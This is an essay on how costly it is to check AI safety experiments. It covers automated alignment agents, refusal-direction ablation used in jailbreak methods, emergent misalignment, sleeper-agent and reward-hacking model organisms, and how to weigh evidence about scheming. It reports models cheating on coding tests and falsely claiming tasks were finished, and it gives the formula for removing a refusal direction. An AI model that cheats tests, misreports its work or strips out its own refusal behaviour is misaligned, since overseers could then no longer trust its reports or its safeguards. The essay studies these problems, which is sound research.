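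The claim that general ability didn't suffer is a null result, and the check behind it was weak. It used 300 questions on general knowledge, 200 maths problems and 200 tests of following instructions. The program rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval fell entirely below the original's, so a method would usually pass even if it lowered scores by up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix says the check only rules out a collapse. A longer test could easily set a tighter limit on the possible loss.

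The scores are also only a proxy for how a model will behave outside the tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. Failures that are too rare or too new to have a benchmark gave them no score to optimise. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research is full of tasks whose results people can't easily judge, and Chen and colleagues' experiment left these out by design.

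A result can be easy to confirm and still disappoint, as an earlier Anthropic experiment shows. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The score was the share of the strong model's potential that the training recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000, as The Decoder reported. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

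In the newer experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to real use than one on a 2-billion-weight model. However, the agent was optimising for Petri scores, and the 65% is also based on Petri scores. A different set of tests would give a fairer comparison with the released model, and running them would take far less work than the search did.

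### Claims about a model's internals

The agents' jailbreak methods also relied on a finding from interpretability research. Arditi and colleagues claimed in a 2024 paper that a single direction in a language model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. This activity is a long list of numbers at each step, and a direction is a particular pattern in that list. The agents combined ordinary safety training with changes to this direction.

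A claim like this is cheap to check because it predicts what will happen if somebody changes one part of the model. If the direction controls refusal, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. For activity x and a direction r of length 1, removing the direction means replacing x with

x − (x · r) r

where x · r measures how strongly the pattern is present. If x is (5, 0) and r is (0.6, 0.8), then x · r is 3, and the new activity is (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4), or (3.2, −2.4). Its product with r is zero, so none of the pattern is left.

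The checker can run 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests with and without the claimed direction removed, which needs no training and probably takes minutes on a small model. People can usually recognise a refusal in seconds. The checker should also remove a random direction as a control, because any large enough change may disrupt a model. The prediction holds if removing the claimed direction cuts refusals of harmful requests from 95 to 5 and removing a random one leaves them near 95.

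The 67% that the agents achieved on jailbreaks is much weaker evidence for the claim, because their methods combined the change with other training. Separating the effects would require an ablation, with about half an hour of training per run. Even a clean result would not show that the direction does nothing else, or that the model has no other way to refuse. A checker cannot test a claim that makes no prediction, such as that a feature "represents" deception.

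### The cheapest adequate checks

The costs below are rough estimates for small models and for claims with complete materials.

| Type of experiment | Cheapest adequate check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failure, with a transcript and an available model | Read the transcript and replay the prompts, about 20 times for a failure that occurs in 15% of runs (an hour or so) | How often the failure happens in ordinary use, and whether there are others |
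| Bug report about a benchmark | Open the faulty item and confirm the fault (minutes) | How many other items are faulty, and how much the scores change |
| Machine-checked proof | Run the proof checker and read the formal statement (minutes to hours) | Whether the written claim means the same as the formal statement |
| Training method with a score on held-out tests | Read the code, retrain once, and score the model on tests that nobody optimised for (about one machine-hour and a few hours of reading) | Behaviour outside the tests, small losses of ability, and whether the gain survives further training |
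| Claim that a model component controls a behaviour | Change the component, change a random one as a control, and count how often the behaviour occurs (minutes of computing) | Whether the component has other effects, and whether other components do the same job |

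## Which safety experiments are expensive to check?

Replaying a reported failure takes little work because somebody has already found it. For five other kinds of safety claim, the checker has to repeat most of the original work or do more than the original team.

| Claim | Cost that dominates a trustworthy check | What a full redo would still leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A model lacks a dangerous trait | Researcher hours, spent on new ways to bring the trait out | Whether prompts that nobody tried would reveal it |
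| A model organism, built in several training stages, behaves in a certain way | Computing, because each stage adds runs | Whether flaws that arise naturally behave the same way |
| An effect appears only in large or long training runs | Computing | Whether it persists in still larger runs |
| AI help changes how well people do a task | Participants' hours and calendar time | Whether newer models would change the result |
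| The evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe | Expert hours | Whether the studies share a wrong assumption |

### Clean results that depend on the prompts

Even with enough trials and a positive control, an experiment can't show that a trait is absent if its prompts never bring it out. For example, one proposed remedy for emergent misalignment from training on insecure code is to mix harmless examples into the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. They asked the fine-tuned models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each, with at least three training seeds. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

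When the questions asked for each answer as a Python string, which made them look a little like the training data, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

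A checker who knows about the insecure code can think of the Python instruction in minutes. But companies train their models on many kinds of text, and outsiders rarely know all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and writing a cue and reading the suspicious answers takes 15 minutes for each. The check takes 250 hours and still misses any behaviour that needs two cues at once.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited another group's experiment, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code that users requested for teaching purposes showed no broad misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data, they found significant misalignment if the test prompts mentioned an educational purpose. Rerunning the earlier study with its original prompts would probably have confirmed the null result, even with many more seeds.

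### Model organisms built in stages

Researchers often train a model organism in several stages, and each stage can change the result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied emergent misalignment in models that learn to reward hack by cheating on coding tests. One way to prevent this misalignment is *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. They wanted to know whether a model could learn this from documents beforehand.

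In one experiment, researchers generated about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them, mixed with ordinary text. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that the model learned to cheat.

Before the reinforcement learning, the model seemed to have learned what the documents taught. On 11 kinds of evaluation, it was more favourable to reward hacking than the original model, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale that averages ten measures of misalignment, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

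Nine scores can form groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only one of these puts the four highest together. If the documents made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance once in 126 times, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008. With three runs on each side, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. A checker has to run the reinforcement learning about nine times to get evidence as strong as the original. All four runs with documents seem to start from the same document-trained model. The checker would have to repeat both the document training and the reinforcement learning to find out whether another such model would behave differently.

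The measures need checking too. Jose and Stastny chose eight of the ten from the 38 in the testing tool Petri, partly because those eight distinguished between models. This may make the differences look larger than they would on the full set.

Studies of inoculation prompting have reached different conclusions. Jose and Stastny found that it kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to cheat. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that it removed misalignment on the usual questions, but that the inoculation prompt, or even a prompt with the opposite meaning, could bring it back. Their models learned from fixed examples, not through reinforcement learning, so all three studies may be right about their own models and tests. Anyone who checks these results with a fourth study will have to work out which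 differences matter.

A replication of another well-known model organism was similarly hard to interpret. Researchers had trained models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with further training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a repeat of this with two Llama models. Whether the behaviour survived depended on the model, the *optimizer* (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and whether the model had learned from answers that another model had first reasoned through. Sometimes the effect was the opposite of the original finding.

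Two options for each of these three choices give eight versions of the organism. To test each version with five seeds, a checker would need 40 runs to create the behaviour and 40 more to try to remove it. If the original team reported one version with one seed, the check takes 40 times as much computing as the original work.

### Large training runs and trials with people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, expects that alignment experiments will often need much less computing power than work on making models more capable. He mentions an exception involving *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. If pre-training produced models that secretly work against their developers, researchers would have to compare different kinds of pre-training, and the experiments could quickly become very large.

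BLOOM's training took nearly a million GPU-hours. Suppose a company trains one model of this size in the usual way and another on filtered text, and reports that only the second is honest. A checker who wants five seeds for each version needs ten runs, or about ten million GPU-hours, which is five times what the company used. Repeating a few segments of the original runs would take far less compute and confirm that both happened as the company described, but it wouldn't show whether the difference would appear again with new seeds.

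The main resource a trial with people needs is participants' time. A repeat of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would need about 880 people to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If a laboratory could host 153 people at a time, as many as took part in the whole original trial, it would need six rounds. Each round of 39 sessions would take almost eight weeks at one session per working day, so all six would take about 11 months. By then, the AI companies would probably have released better models, and the results would apply to old ones. A statistician could check the original analysis in days, but the trial would still have too few participants.

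### Combining the evidence

Before a company releases a powerful system, someone has to combine results like these into one judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call this an *overall safety assessment*. It estimates the probability that the system isn't *scheming*, which means pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that AI agents could produce assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong, even if none of the agents intends harm.

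Bowkis and colleagues start from a distinction that Leike drew in 2024. A *crisp* task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as when they decide what a paper implies. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as seeing whether a photograph contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge.

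Many alignment experiments take a lot of work to check because they rely on proxies. Researchers who want a more capable model can usually measure the capability they want, but nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm and count how often it does. Alignment researchers instead use honesty tests, model organisms and signals from inside the model, and then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system. Even tasks that look well defined require judgement. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret the model's answers.

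Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors within a study from errors in combining studies. The deception team would make the first if it concluded from a 10% rate on its own prompts that the model was honest with real users. In the second, each study is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the people combining them misjudge how those uncertainties are related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how models behave.

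Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper is reassuring 90% of the time if the model isn't scheming and 50% if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results are (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is, so the chance of scheming falls to 0.07%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that in this case a scheming model would look just as reassuring as an honest one. The probability of ten reassuring results from a scheming model is then

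0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 3.6%

compared with 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, from an honest one. The chance of scheming falls only to 2.5%, which is about 35 times higher than the first answer. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 2.4%.

Checking the ten papers separately wouldn't reveal what they have in common. The checker also has to compare them, and that work grows faster than the number of papers. Ten papers make 45 pairs and 100 papers make 4,950. At ten minutes per pair, comparing 100 papers would take 825 hours. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can also be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent.

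### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

People make these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be harder to find in research by AI agents:

- Developers train agents on human approval. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents can make mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model it is testing. A reviewer might not think to look for that.
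- Agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.
- Copies of a model share weights and training data, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- Agents produce more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly and gives an assessment more studies to combine.

The volume of research mainly makes checking take longer, while the other reasons mainly reduce the share of problems that checking catches. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, so approval affects them too, though to a different degree.

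Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples but don't measure how long checking takes or how often it catches errors. They mention that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures, from the developers' own tests, show that agents often produce misleading work, but the tests caught it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on harder tasks. That seems plausible, but they don't say how quickly it would happen.

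### Carlsmith's grounds for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful about experiments. He sorts research by how other people can evaluate it.

| Type of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Reducing how often a model cheats | Easiest to evaluate |
| Normal science | Compare the interpretation with the data, test its predictions, and sometimes check the mathematics | Showing that training on insecure code causes wider misalignment | About as hard as biology or physics, with reason for optimism |
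| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Describing new threats, or planning an overall safety strategy | The most worrying |

Formal methods can also help. Carlsmith thinks people have a decent record of judging whether mathematics is correct, even without a proof checker. He classifies research by how others can test it, regardless of how original the idea is. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could evaluate its predictions and mathematics.

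Carlsmith's main reason for optimism is that people have a good record of judging experimental science, and alignment researchers have unusually good conditions for it. They can examine and change a model's internals and repeat tests at computer speed, whereas a neuroscientist has limited access to a brain. AI companies also have strong economic reasons to solve the same problem in fields such as biology. Carlsmith suggests that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors largely through research that others could test empirically or formally.

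He acknowledges, however, that a team can retry a capabilities experiment that fails because of a hidden mistake, but may not get a second attempt after a mistake in the case for releasing a dangerous system. He also considers making that case partly conceptual work. So he largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about overall safety assessments, but they differ more over how far further experiments can correct a wrong interpretation.

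Bowkis and colleagues agree that this often works. For example, many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and gave up the idea after an 1887 experiment and Einstein's theory of 1905. But they worry that, for alignment, the correction might come only when a released system causes harm. Carlsmith would probably answer that researchers can learn a lot before then, which is true provided that some later experiments don't rely on the same proxy as the earlier ones.

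### Testing what the AI produces

*Automation collapse*, an online post, argues that if people can't judge an AI's reasoning, testing what it produces doesn't avoid the problem. It describes three levels of automation. In the first, people design the overall method for producing a safe system and AI fills in the details. In the second, AI agents design the method and people judge it only by test results. In the third, people also read the agents' reasoning and check whether it is valid.

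According to the post, judging by results alone takes people back to the first level. Good results are reassuring only if there is a sound reason to think the tests would catch an unsafe system. Someone has to write down that reason, and it needs as much scrutiny as a method people designed themselves. The agents may speed up the search for a method enormously, but showing that the tests are good enough still takes about as much work as before.

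The automated alignment researchers that Chen and colleagues built worked mostly at this second level, because fixed benchmarks determined which training methods were best. This saved people a lot of checking, and the post acknowledges that automation may make progress much faster. But the reason for trusting the benchmarks must also hold for methods that the agents selected for their high scores, and it did not hold when the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

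Reading the reasoning avoids this, but it can be difficult even when the finding looks simple. *Automation collapse* describes an agent that keeps rewording a harmless prompt until a model misbehaves. The final prompt may look natural even though no user would be likely to write it. A checker can confirm in a minute that the prompt makes the model misbehave. But to decide whether this is evidence of a misaligned model, the checker needs to know how the agent found the prompt and what counts as a realistic one.

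### Does a longer check help?

When a question is fuzzy, a check may take longer, or it may miss some errors no matter how long it takes. The difference matters to a team deciding how many hours to spend on it.

In the invented case, 30% of results are wrong and ten hours of checking catch 60% of those. If a fuzzy question makes the checker half as fast, ten hours catch only 37% of the wrong results. If the checker works at the usual speed but half of the wrong results contain a fault that the chosen proxy can't reveal, ten hours catch 30% of them. Both cases assume Lijo's curve of diminishing returns for the errors the checker can find.

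| Hours of checking | Wrong among accepted results if the check is only slow | Wrong among accepted results if the proxy hides half of the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 23% |
| 20 | 15% | 20% |
| 40 | 6% | 18% |
| 80 | 1% | 18% |

After ten hours, the two cases look almost the same. After 80 hours, the slow check has caught nearly everything, although a 40-hour redo would have been better. With the faulty proxy, the extra hours achieve almost nothing, and redoing all 100 experiments with the same proxy would take 4,000 hours and still leave 15 of them wrong.

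The experiments on emergent misalignment look more like the second case. Dubiński and colleagues could have asked their eight ordinary questions thousands more times without learning how often the models misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training data. Jose and Stastny's 11 kinds of evaluation agreed with each other, but none predicted what further training would do. In both studies, a different kind of test exposed the problem and didn't take long to run. The Python instruction was a few lines of text, and the reinforcement learning usually lasted 24 steps. But someone had to think of these tests, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

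Two studies can't show how common hidden faults are. Checkers can probably settle some fuzzy questions with more time. For example, if the deception team's checkers disagree about whether a hedged answer is a lie, they can write down a definition and go through the disputed answers together.

A team that suspects a hidden fault should spend some of its hours on a different measure. In the second case, spending 40 hours on the original proxy leaves 18% of the accepted results wrong. If the team instead spends 20 hours on that proxy and 20 on a new measure that catches half of the hidden faults, about 12% of the accepted results are wrong. The gain disappears if the new measure misses the same faults, as another set of honesty questions might if none of them resembled the training data.
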